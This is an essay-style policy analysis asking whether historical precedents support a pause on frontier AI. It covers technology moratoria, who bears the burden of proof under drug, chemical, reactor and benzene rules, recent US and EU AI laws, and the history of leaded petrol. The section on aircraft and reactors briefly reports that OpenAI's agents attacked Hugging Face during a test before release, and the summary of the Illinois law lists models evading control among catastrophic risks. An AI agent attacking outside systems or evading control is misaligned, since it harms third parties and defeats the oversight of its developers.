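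These three collections overlap, so they are weaker evidence than three independent searches would be. Grace credits Maas's spreadsheet as an inspiration, and her list and the AI Impacts list both include fracking, recreational drugs and human genetic engineering.

Maas thinks that the true number of cases is higher, because unbuilt technologies leave few records. Far fewer people remember a weapon that a committee rejected than remember the atomic bomb. Sometimes nobody recorded or published the decision. Sometimes so little trace of a technology exists that historians have no reason to think anybody could have built it. And when historians find an abandoned project, they may assume that its sponsors gave it up only because it could never have worked.

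Maas is probably right that we undercount restraint, and we can be fairly sure that more cases exist than he has found. But most of the ideas that engineers dropped without a trace were presumably just bad, so finding the files would add few cases of restraint. There is also no register of alarming technologies that went ahead, turned out fine and stopped seeming alarming. We therefore don't know whether a complete search would make restraint look more common or less.

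### Which cases survive a closer look

A case is a precedent for a pause only if somebody held back on purpose, which rules out some of Maas's examples. Weavers did without the flying shuttle because they hadn't thought of it. Electric cars around 1900 had heavy batteries and a short range, which seems to explain their decline better than ideas about masculinity do. Even the Japanese ban on guns is doubtful, because the shoguns licensed and limited guns without abolishing them, and farmers kept using them against wild animals.

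Other projects ended because they cost too much or weren't useful enough. Nuclear-powered aircraft worried people, but they were extremely expensive, and long-range missiles made them unnecessary. It is hard to think of a target that would have needed Teller's bomb. Maas accepts that in some cases the people in charge thought a technology wouldn't work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. He says they seem to have acted out of real concern about risks, treaties, their international standing or public pressure in "a few cases", which is far fewer than a reader might assume from a list of 160.

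But restraint can itself make a technology expensive. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. A utility that chose gas because it was cheaper was making an ordinary business decision, but regulators were a large part of the reason nuclear cost more. Until about 1970, nuclear plants had been getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity. The higher costs then led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about how to build them cheaply and safely.

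Many bans restrict the use of a technology but allow research. Laws against cloning people, for example, let scientists continue cloning animals. Such bans are imperfect precedents for a halt to training AI models. But limits on use can also slow development, as they did in the American nuclear industry, and some restraints apply to research directly. Opponents of geoengineering have prevented even small experiments. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing biological weapons as well as keeping them, though the Soviet Union signed it and secretly continued its program.

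It is harder to find a technology that people gave up when it was already making a lot of money. The ozone-damaging CFCs are probably the best example. Companies worldwide were using them in refrigerators and spray cans when governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, although chemical companies were already developing substitutes to sell instead. Germany went further when it closed working nuclear reactors. Most of the other restrained technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering, never had an established industry to defend them. Frontier AI already has one, and Maas himself thinks restraint was easier where a project had no profitable uses along the way.

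### A share of what?

How common restraint is depends on what we divide by. One option is to count all inventions, using the more than 12 million patents that the American patent office has issued. If all of Maas's 160 candidates were genuine and each corresponded to a single patent, people would have held back about one invention in 75,000. By this count, Belrose is plainly right that restraint is rare, and people who favour restraint don't dispute it. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply to Belrose and Barnett, Heninger writes that governments do not ban most technologies or stifle them with regulation. But he also finds it hard to imagine how a ballpoint pen could threaten human survival, and most of the 12 million patents are for things like ballpoint pens. Grace can also be right, because most patented inventions are never pursued far enough to reach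 a shop.

The share presumably rises if we count only valuable technologies, but nobody has a complete list of those, and the answer depends on how finely we divide them. Nuclear power, for example, counts as restrained in Italy but not in France. Restraint of the atomic bomb failed completely if we count the bomb as one technology, since the United States built and used it, but mostly succeeded if we count national programmes. Of the 31 to 38 countries that at least considered a programme, about ten have nuclear weapons now, so roughly 70% stopped short or gave their weapons up. Both ways of counting are accurate, but the 70% will not do much to reassure someone who thinks one dangerous AI system anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

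Most people in this dispute care about what share of the technologies feared in advance were paused. Heninger thinks that governments often ban scary-sounding technologies, such as weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of medical research, or regulate them until nobody finds them worth developing. He adds that the bans work only sometimes, and only after a concerted effort. He gives examples but doesn't estimate the share.

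Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, names human cloning, human germline engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and his examples closely resemble those in its 2023 letter. Human cloning is a good example, because scientists have cloned many mammals and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. The germline ban has mostly held, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court sent him to prison. Eugenics is a poor example of restraint in advance, because American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws before they stopped. The Soviet Union developed advanced bioweapons for years after promising not to.

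A fair count would need a record of what people feared before they knew the outcome. In the early 1970s prominent doctors and theologians wanted to halt work on in-vitro fertilisation, which produced its first baby in 1978. The procedure is now so routine that few people listing frightening technologies today would include it, and leaving it out makes restraint look more common than it was. A banned technology tends to keep its frightening reputation because people never get used to it.

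Even a very short list of precedents gives no clear success rate for pauses. The commenter under Elmore's essay who looked for earlier threats to human survival could think of only nuclear weapons, some bioweapons research and perhaps CFCs. Governments eventually restricted all three, but only after they had been developed, so the success rate is 100% if later restrictions count and zero if only pauses before development count. CFCs also don't belong on a list of technologies feared in advance, because chemists invented them in 1928 and the warning about the ozone layer came in 1974.

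### Five moratoria

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT that April. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that in July the group published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The letter asked only for caution about linking other animal DNA to plasmids. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, also signed it.

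The halt was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers and journalists. The participants replaced the moratorium with the principle that researchers should plan containment into each experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, wasn't satisfied and stopped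 some of the work again for about half a year.

The United States paused gain-of-function research by restricting federal funding. In 2011 two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The following January, flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House announced that the government would fund no new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily, but privately funded research could continue.

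The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. The government had promised to lift the pause once it had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. This took until December 2017, when a review process for the most dangerous proposals replaced the pause. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again, pending a stricter policy.

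The moratorium on nuclear tests began in early November 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all testing as they opened talks on a ban. They had signed no agreement, and each country kept to the moratorium only as long as it thought the others would. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but it did not resume testing. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded.

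The three countries reached a treaty in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. It has no end date and bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not join, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, though they never passed a moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. When the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, the EU denied that there was a moratorium, but a panel found in 2006 that there had been one. By then the EU had adopted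 the rules, and in May 2004 it had approved a modified sweetcorn, though only for import as food. Over the next two decades it approved only one new crop for European farmers to grow, a potato that its maker soon withdrew. In 2015 the EU allowed member countries to ban the growing of even approved crops, and more than half of them did so.

Germany's moratorium was the only one of the five with a fixed length. On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended for three months her government's recent extension of German reactors' working lives. The government had the oldest reactors shut down while experts reviewed all seventeen. By the end of June, parliament had voted to keep eight reactors closed permanently and to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of an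 energy shortage. But an earlier government had already legislated in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's extension was only a few months old, so the moratorium returned Germany to its earlier policy.

| Moratorium | What would end it | How long it lasted | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A conference on the risks | 7 months | Containment rules, later loosened |
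| US funding of gain-of-function research, 2014 | A review and a new policy | 3 years 2 months | Case-by-case review, then a new suspension in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | No agreed condition | 2 years 10 months | Renewed testing, then a permanent partial ban in 1963 |
| New GM crops in the EU, 1998 | Rules on labelling and tracing | About 5½ years | Approvals, almost all for import |
| German nuclear reactors, 2011 | The end of three months | 3 months | A permanent phase-out |

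### Are pauses either short or permanent?

Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that moratoriums seem to fall into two broad types, those that are quickly lifted and those that later become indefinite legal bans. He put recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in the first group, and nuclear testing, human cloning and human germline editing in the second. He used Germany to show how a temporary pause can become entrenched.

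Recombinant DNA and Germany fit his description well. The gain-of-function pause fits less well, because it lasted more than six times as long as the pause the Future of Life Institute wanted, and the government brought it back less than eight years after lifting it. The European halt on GM crops doesn't fit either type, because it officially ended after more than five years but most European farmers still couldn't grow the crops.

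The 1958 moratorium covered all nuclear tests but collapsed, and the 1963 treaty was a new agreement that covered fewer. Barnett leaves out the collapse and treats the treaty as the moratorium written into law. In his reply for AI Impacts, Heninger suggests that test bans probably helped to stop nuclear weapons from getting more powerful, and notes that the largest explosion was in 1961. But that explosion came just after the moratorium collapsed, and military planners had less use for enormous bombs as missiles became more accurate. The treaty may therefore be only part of the reason that later explosions were no larger.

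Three of the five pauses were meant to last until somebody had assessed the risks or written some rules, and all three ended once that had happened. Ending them took a conference or a new policy, which was always clearly achievable, and nobody had to prove that recombinant DNA, altered viruses or modified crops were safe. Alexis Hunt's proposal for an eighteen-month pause while governments write rules for AI has the same form. The Statement on Superintelligence would require broad scientific consensus and strong public support, a much more demanding condition than any of the five moratoria had, so their record gives little reason to expect that such a pause would end soon. The record does count against Hanson's claim that committees which hold back a change never go on to allow it, though he could fairly point to what happened to European farmers.

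Germany's pause on nuclear power had a fixed end date but became permanent, so an end date does not always prevent a permanent ban. Opponents there had been preparing their case for decades.

Barnett also described how governments can stop a technology without a moratorium, by adding requirements until building it is still legal but hardly anyone does. His example is American nuclear power, whose capacity has been essentially flat since 1990. Heninger begins with the same industry. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear plant started after that year would open in the United States until 2023. The person might have expected a war or an economic collapse, but regulators kept tightening the rules while the rest of the economy carried on. Heninger says most of his evidence is about global pauses that have lasted around 50 years. Many of these are still in force, so nobody knows how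 long they will last.

Bans with no end date can also change. Britain forbids doctors to alter the DNA that children inherit, but in 2015 Parliament made an exception for a treatment that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy and carry a little DNA of their own. These cases show that a pause can end after several years, collapse, or be replaced by a narrower restriction. Barnett offered his two types as a broad generalisation, and a handful of famous cases can't show how often it holds.

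### What Belrose's sentence can truthfully mean

The word "enforce" makes Belrose's claim easier to defend. Biologists stopped their own work in 1974, and the three nuclear powers could not compel one another in 1958. The American government withheld money from virologists but did not forbid their experiments. Only the European and German governments used the law to stop companies from doing what they wanted. If she means that governments rarely compel developers to stop work on a new technology, she is right, even if every case Maas has collected is genuine.

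Belrose would be wrong if she meant that a pause on AI would be unprecedented, or that governments leave dangerous technologies alone. When many people have seriously feared a technology, governments or scientists have often restrained it, though usually only partly and often late. Nobody has counted carefully enough to say whether this happens most of the time. Halting the development of something already very profitable is much rarer, and the record supports her on that narrower point.

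A higher count of how often people have held technologies back would not by itself help supporters of a pause either. The FDA's ban on strep A vaccine trials clearly belongs in that count, but if it delayed a vaccine that would have worked, it is also a reason to wish people had shown less restraint.

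## Where the law already makes the maker prove safety

In the United States, a new medicine is illegal to sell until its maker persuades a regulator to approve it. A tally of pauses would still list medicine among the technologies that governments leave alone, because the country has never paused the development of medicines in general. So Belrose could be right that governments rarely pause new technologies but wrong about who bears the burden of proof. Laws that put this burden on the maker differ in how much the maker has to show and in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

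### Medicines

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, an American company could sell almost any drug without prior approval. If officials thought a drug was adulterated or falsely labelled, they had to go to court and prove it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour but did not test for toxicity, which no law required. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

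Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. Section 505 made it illegal to ship a new drug across state lines unless the maker had filed an application with full reports of its safety tests. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, showed that the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe, so inconclusive evidence counted against the maker. But if officials did nothing for 60 days, which they could extend to 180, the application took effect and the company could start selling the drug.

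Thalidomide nearly reached the market because of that deadline. Frances Kelsey received the application in September 1960 and blocked it by repeatedly telling the company that its file was incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, because the 1938 Act exempted drugs under investigation. The FDA later counted 17 affected children born in the United States.

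The 1962 amendments dealt with both weaknesses. A company now had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, however long that took, and had to submit earlier test results before trying a drug on people. Congress also made companies provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which it defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The requirement to prove that a drug works had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well enough as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and worthless medicines since 1959, and the thalidomide disaster won him the votes to pass the amendments.

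Congress also applied the new test to drugs already on sale. By 1984 the FDA had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of them for decades, so society had not reliably learned what these drugs were good for by using them.

Drug law does not require strict proof of safety. The statute requires tests "by all methods reasonably applicable", and the FDA approves drugs with dangerous side effects if the benefits are large enough. Trials can also miss rare harms. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 people will include no deaths from it. Drug companies have met this burden thousands of times because the standard is achievable, whereas Barnett feared that a demand for proof would mean an indefinite ban on AI. The FDA can also withdraw a drug when rare deaths appear later, but withdrawing a technology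 would not help if the harm had already killed everyone.

### Chemicals

American law has required much less of companies that make industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over whatever safety data it had, but it did not have to run any tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. If the EPA did not act in time, the company could begin production. Companies could also keep making the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use.

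The EPA could order tests, but it generally had to find first that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that large numbers of people or large amounts of it were involved. The first finding was hard to make without the tests. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable and that no less burdensome measure would be adequate. In 1989, after about ten years of work, it banned most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not properly considered milder measures, even though asbestos was by then one of the best-documented causes of cancer in the world.

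Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but warn that requiring very strong evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and they cite the old debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. The chemicals law supports their argument. It also rewarded companies for not looking for dangers, an incentive that a commenter on Elmore's essay had complained about.

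Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016. The EPA must now decide on each new chemical before anyone makes it for sale. If it has too little information, it must restrict or forbid production until it has more. It can also order tests more easily, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It must still find an unreasonable risk before restricting a chemical already in use. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies were still importing.

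The European Union went further in 2006 with a regulation called REACH. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", prohibits making or selling a chemical in quantities of a tonne or more a year unless the company has registered it. Larger quantities require more tests. REACH also covers chemicals that were already on the market, whose makers had until 2018 at the latest to register them.

The rule is less strict than the slogan suggests. At registration, the European Chemicals Agency checks whether the file is complete, not whether the data are good, and the company can start production after three weeks if it hears nothing. The company therefore has only a burden of production. For some especially dangerous chemicals, companies also have the burden of persuasion. After a set date, they may not use these chemicals unless they show that the risks are adequately controlled, or that the benefits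 outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict any other chemical, officials have to show that the risk is unacceptable, even though the law expressly invokes the precautionary principle.

| Law | What the maker of a new product must supply | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Adequate tests of safety | Sale after 60 days |
| US drugs, 1962 | The same, plus controlled trials showing that the drug works | No sale |
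| US chemicals, 1976 | Whatever data it already has | Production after 90 days |
| US chemicals, 2016 | The data it has, plus any tests the EPA orders | No production |
| EU chemicals, 2006 | A complete file, with more tests for larger quantities | Production after three weeks |

### Aircraft and reactors

The American government has certified aircraft designs since 1927. Today the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate after finding that a design meets its published standards. Dean Ball is mostly right to call these standards a checklist, but the ones for airliners include a requirement close to what Max Tegmark wanted. The manufacturer must show that any failure of the aircraft's systems that would prevent a safe landing is "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Companies can fly prototypes under an experimental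 certificate while they collect the evidence.

The burden of proof begins earlier for nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it illegal for a company to own or run a reactor without a licence, which the government could grant only if it found that the plant would adequately protect public health and safety. A company first needed a permit to build the plant and then a licence to operate it. When the Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, trade unions objected that the commission had not yet found that the reactor would be safe to run. In 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission, so the builders could leave the full proof until they applied to operate the plant, at the risk of having spent their money on a reactor they could never switch on. They got their licence, and in 1966 part of the core melted, though nobody was hurt.

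A regulator could adapt this two-stage system to AI, with one permit for training and another for release, but it would need to ask for more evidence at the first stage than the Atomic Energy Commission did. A reactor under construction has no fuel in it and can't melt down, whereas developers run a model throughout its training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

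### Benzene

The best legal precedent for Belrose's position is a Supreme Court decision about benzene, a chemical found in petrol. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It knew benzene caused leukaemia at much higher levels. Since nobody had established a safe level, OSHA assumed there wasn't one and chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The oil industry challenged the new limit in court.

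In 1980 the Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, said OSHA had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk to health. He explained that whoever proposes a rule in American administrative proceedings normally has the burden of proof. Congress had shifted that burden onto industry in some laws about toxic substances, but not in the law on workplace safety. Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought this made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA adopted the same limit again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

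So there is a legal presumption that whoever wants a new restriction must justify it. However, it applies to agencies using powers Congress has given them, and Stevens took for granted that Congress could put the burden elsewhere. The standard was also lower than Belrose's. OSHA had to prove only that there was probably a significant risk that benzene at 10 parts per million would kill people, not that it was already doing so. Stevens thought a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, though a one-in-a-billion chance clearly would not be. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI far above one in a thousand, but a court would still want to know how they arrived at their estimates.

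### Do these rules always come late?

Elmore's critic argued that rules requiring makers to prove safety come only after people have been hurt. An opponent in the thread accused the critic of wanting to treat AI developers like drug makers before 1938. The critic denied this and favoured targeted rules for foreseeable harms.

The critic is right about the history of medicines, aircraft and industrial chemicals. Congress acted on drug safety after the sulfanilamide deaths, on aircraft 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight and after many fatal crashes, and on chemicals after DDT and PCBs had spread around the world. But legislators have sometimes acted before harm occurred.

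Civil nuclear power is the most familiar case. Congress required licenses for private power reactors in 1954, when no company had one and so none had harmed anyone. The example is weaker than it looks, because people already knew from the atomic bombs what radiation does, and because the 1954 Act loosened the law. An Act of 1946 had allowed only the government to own reactors, and licensing let companies own them too. Private space launches are similar. Congress began licensing them in 1984, when hardly any had taken place, but governments had been launching rockets for decades, and some had exploded.

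Genetically modified crops are a better test. In 1990 the European Community (now the EU) adopted a directive requiring official consent before anyone released a genetically modified organism, whether in a field trial or for sale. The applicant had to assess the risks to health and the environment. The first genetically modified food crop, an American tomato, went on sale four years later. Nobody then had decades of experience with such crops, and none had caused a disaster. The guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference were also written before any known harm, though they applied mainly to federally funded research.

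So early rules are possible, but they seem uncommon. In these examples, unlike with AI, little or no established industry existed to object. The crop directive also doesn't prove that acting early is wise, since decades of research have found these foods safe. The critic would probably call it a good example of what goes wrong when governments regulate on the basis of theory.

The commenter who had pointed to certified bridges and toys objected to copying old practice at all. Copying it does need a justification, but so does copying current practice. Regulators approve drugs, airliners and reactors in advance, but most products go on sale without anyone's permission. Even the European CE mark on a typical electronic gadget is just the manufacturer's own declaration that it meets the rules. Manufacturers are responsible for the safety of nearly everything on sale, but they have to prove safety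 first only for certain kinds of product. The two sides disagree about whether AI belongs among them.

The commenter added that courts hold producers liable if they ignore a known danger, even when no regulator covers it, and that a careless AI developer could be criminally negligent. Producers do have this duty, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof to them. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury, and can do so only after the harm has happened.

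### What AI developers have to show

By December 2026 several laws covered frontier AI directly. They mostly require developers to publish information, and none of those described below requires a company to get government approval before training or releasing a general-purpose model.

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the strictest of them in some respects. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that the model has "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can try to rebut the presumption with well-supported arguments that its model is an exception. Unless it succeeds, it must also test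 the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

The maker does have a burden of proof here, but only over whether the extra duties apply. A provider that accepts them can release the model without waiting for the Commission to respond. The Commission can later ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it for refusing, but it has to justify doing so. The Act is closer to drug law in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Once those rules apply, makers will have to have a system assessed for compliance before selling it, though in most cases they will do the assessment themselves.

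California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. Even under that version, the company would have judged the risk before release, and the state could have challenged its judgment afterwards.

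Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar, except that Illinois also requires an independent audit. Some duties, including whistleblower protection, start in January 2027, and the audits and published frameworks start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

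An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them. It must publish its risk assessments before or at the same time as it releases the model.

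The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and must see all reasonably necessary materials. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but isn't asked to certify that the models are safe. A company could therefore pass by carefully following a weak framework, though it would have to publish that framework.

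The bill gives officials no power to reject a model as unsafe, though one clause resembles a licence requirement. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, under a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, but nothing about the model.

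There is no comparable federal law. The accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Several proposals would go further, but they differ widely on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would make large developers test their models and submit to outside evaluators. Under this draft, only the Department of Commerce could try to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The danger would have to be foreseeable, near-term and about as large as in the Illinois definition. The department would bear the burden of proof, much as OSHA did with benzene.

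Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet introduced as a bill, that would require companies to demonstrate the safety of high-risk AI systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez uses the language of drug law. One condition for lifting the moratorium is that the government review AI products before release to ensure that they are "safe and effective", as quoted in Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, a newsletter article hostile to the bill.

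Opponents doubt that drug-style approval can work for AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that nobody has settled what "proven safe" means, who would define it or how long the proof would take. It adds that requiring approval for tools that generate speech may be unconstitutional. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release can't determine how a system will behave in use, and notes that we don't imprison everyone just because anyone could commit a crime. But we do make surgeons and airline pilots qualify before they start work, and we keep checking on them afterward. The complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Congress could write "safe" into the drug law of 1938 and leave the details to officials because pharmacologists already knew how to test for poison, but the tests for a dangerous AI model are much less settled.

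Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest the states may move faster.

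## What followed when technologies were restrained and when they were not

The custom of letting people develop new technologies first and regulating them later supports a presumption against pausing AI only if it has worked. Dangers that were missed count against the custom, while false alarms and restraints on technologies whose benefits outweighed their harms count in its favour. Mistakes of excessive caution are harder to trace, because someone who dies for lack of a medicine that nobody developed isn't recorded as a victim of caution.

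### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from knocking, or exploding unevenly in the engine. This let carmakers build more powerful engines. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'gift of God'?*, 1985). He expected lead dust to hang in the air along busy streets.

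An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments on the health effects of leaded gasoline. The head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether people were at risk. He suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked about the effects on health, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the question had received very serious consideration but that nobody had collected experimental data. General Motors and its partner DuPont were still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

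Sales of leaded gasoline began in February 1923. General Motors paid for a study of the exhaust fumes by the US Bureau of Mines. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, a new company set up to sell the lead additive, had obtained the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication.

Over five days in October 1924, five of the 49 men working with tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe lead poisoning. At least six men had already died at two other plants. Workers at one of these, a DuPont plant, called it the House of the Butterflies, because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. In May 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, spoke of 11 to 15 deaths, while Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* gives at least 17.

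New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after a fifth man died from handling the concentrated lead additive, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that exhaust fumes posed little danger to the public. The deaths did not contradict this, since drivers bought the additive heavily diluted. But Henderson and other scientists objected that the bureau had used unsuitable experimental conditions and that the industry had paid for the work.

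Ethyl stopped selling the fuel on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought together companies, trade unions and health experts in Washington. He told them that no federal law would let him control sales even if they found the fuel harmful. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had full authority if petrol had been a food.

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired to study the hazards at its plants, said the company would stop distributing leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was an actual hazard. But he thought nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". M. de M. Touart, the medical director of a New York hospital, argued that because the fuel was under suspicion, companies should keep it off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. *Clair Patterson and Robert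 Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reprints both statements and shows how Kehoe's position came to govern American policy on lead for about forty years.

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report within months. The committee's January report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body eventually caused poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. It therefore wanted the government to continue the investigation with public money. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice instead and left further research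 to the industry. Sales resumed in June 1926.

The burden of proof decided the outcome, because the committee had established neither that leaded petrol was harmful nor that it was safe. Kehoe's rule allowed sales on that evidence, while Touart's would have stopped them. Ethyl had in effect observed a voluntary pause of about thirteen months, but it did little for the public. The experts had only a few months to look for a disease that might take years to appear, and when they ran out of time, the critics still had to prove harm.

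Proving it was also harder than Kehoe's promise suggested. He became Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory that the lead industry had built for him, which he later described as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. He taught that some lead in the body was natural, and that people excreted about as much as they took in. At the 1925 conference, Kehoe had reported that even his unexposed laboratory animals had absorbed lead. Henderson noticed that this was a problem for such research, since an exposed group looks normal if the comparison group is contaminated too.

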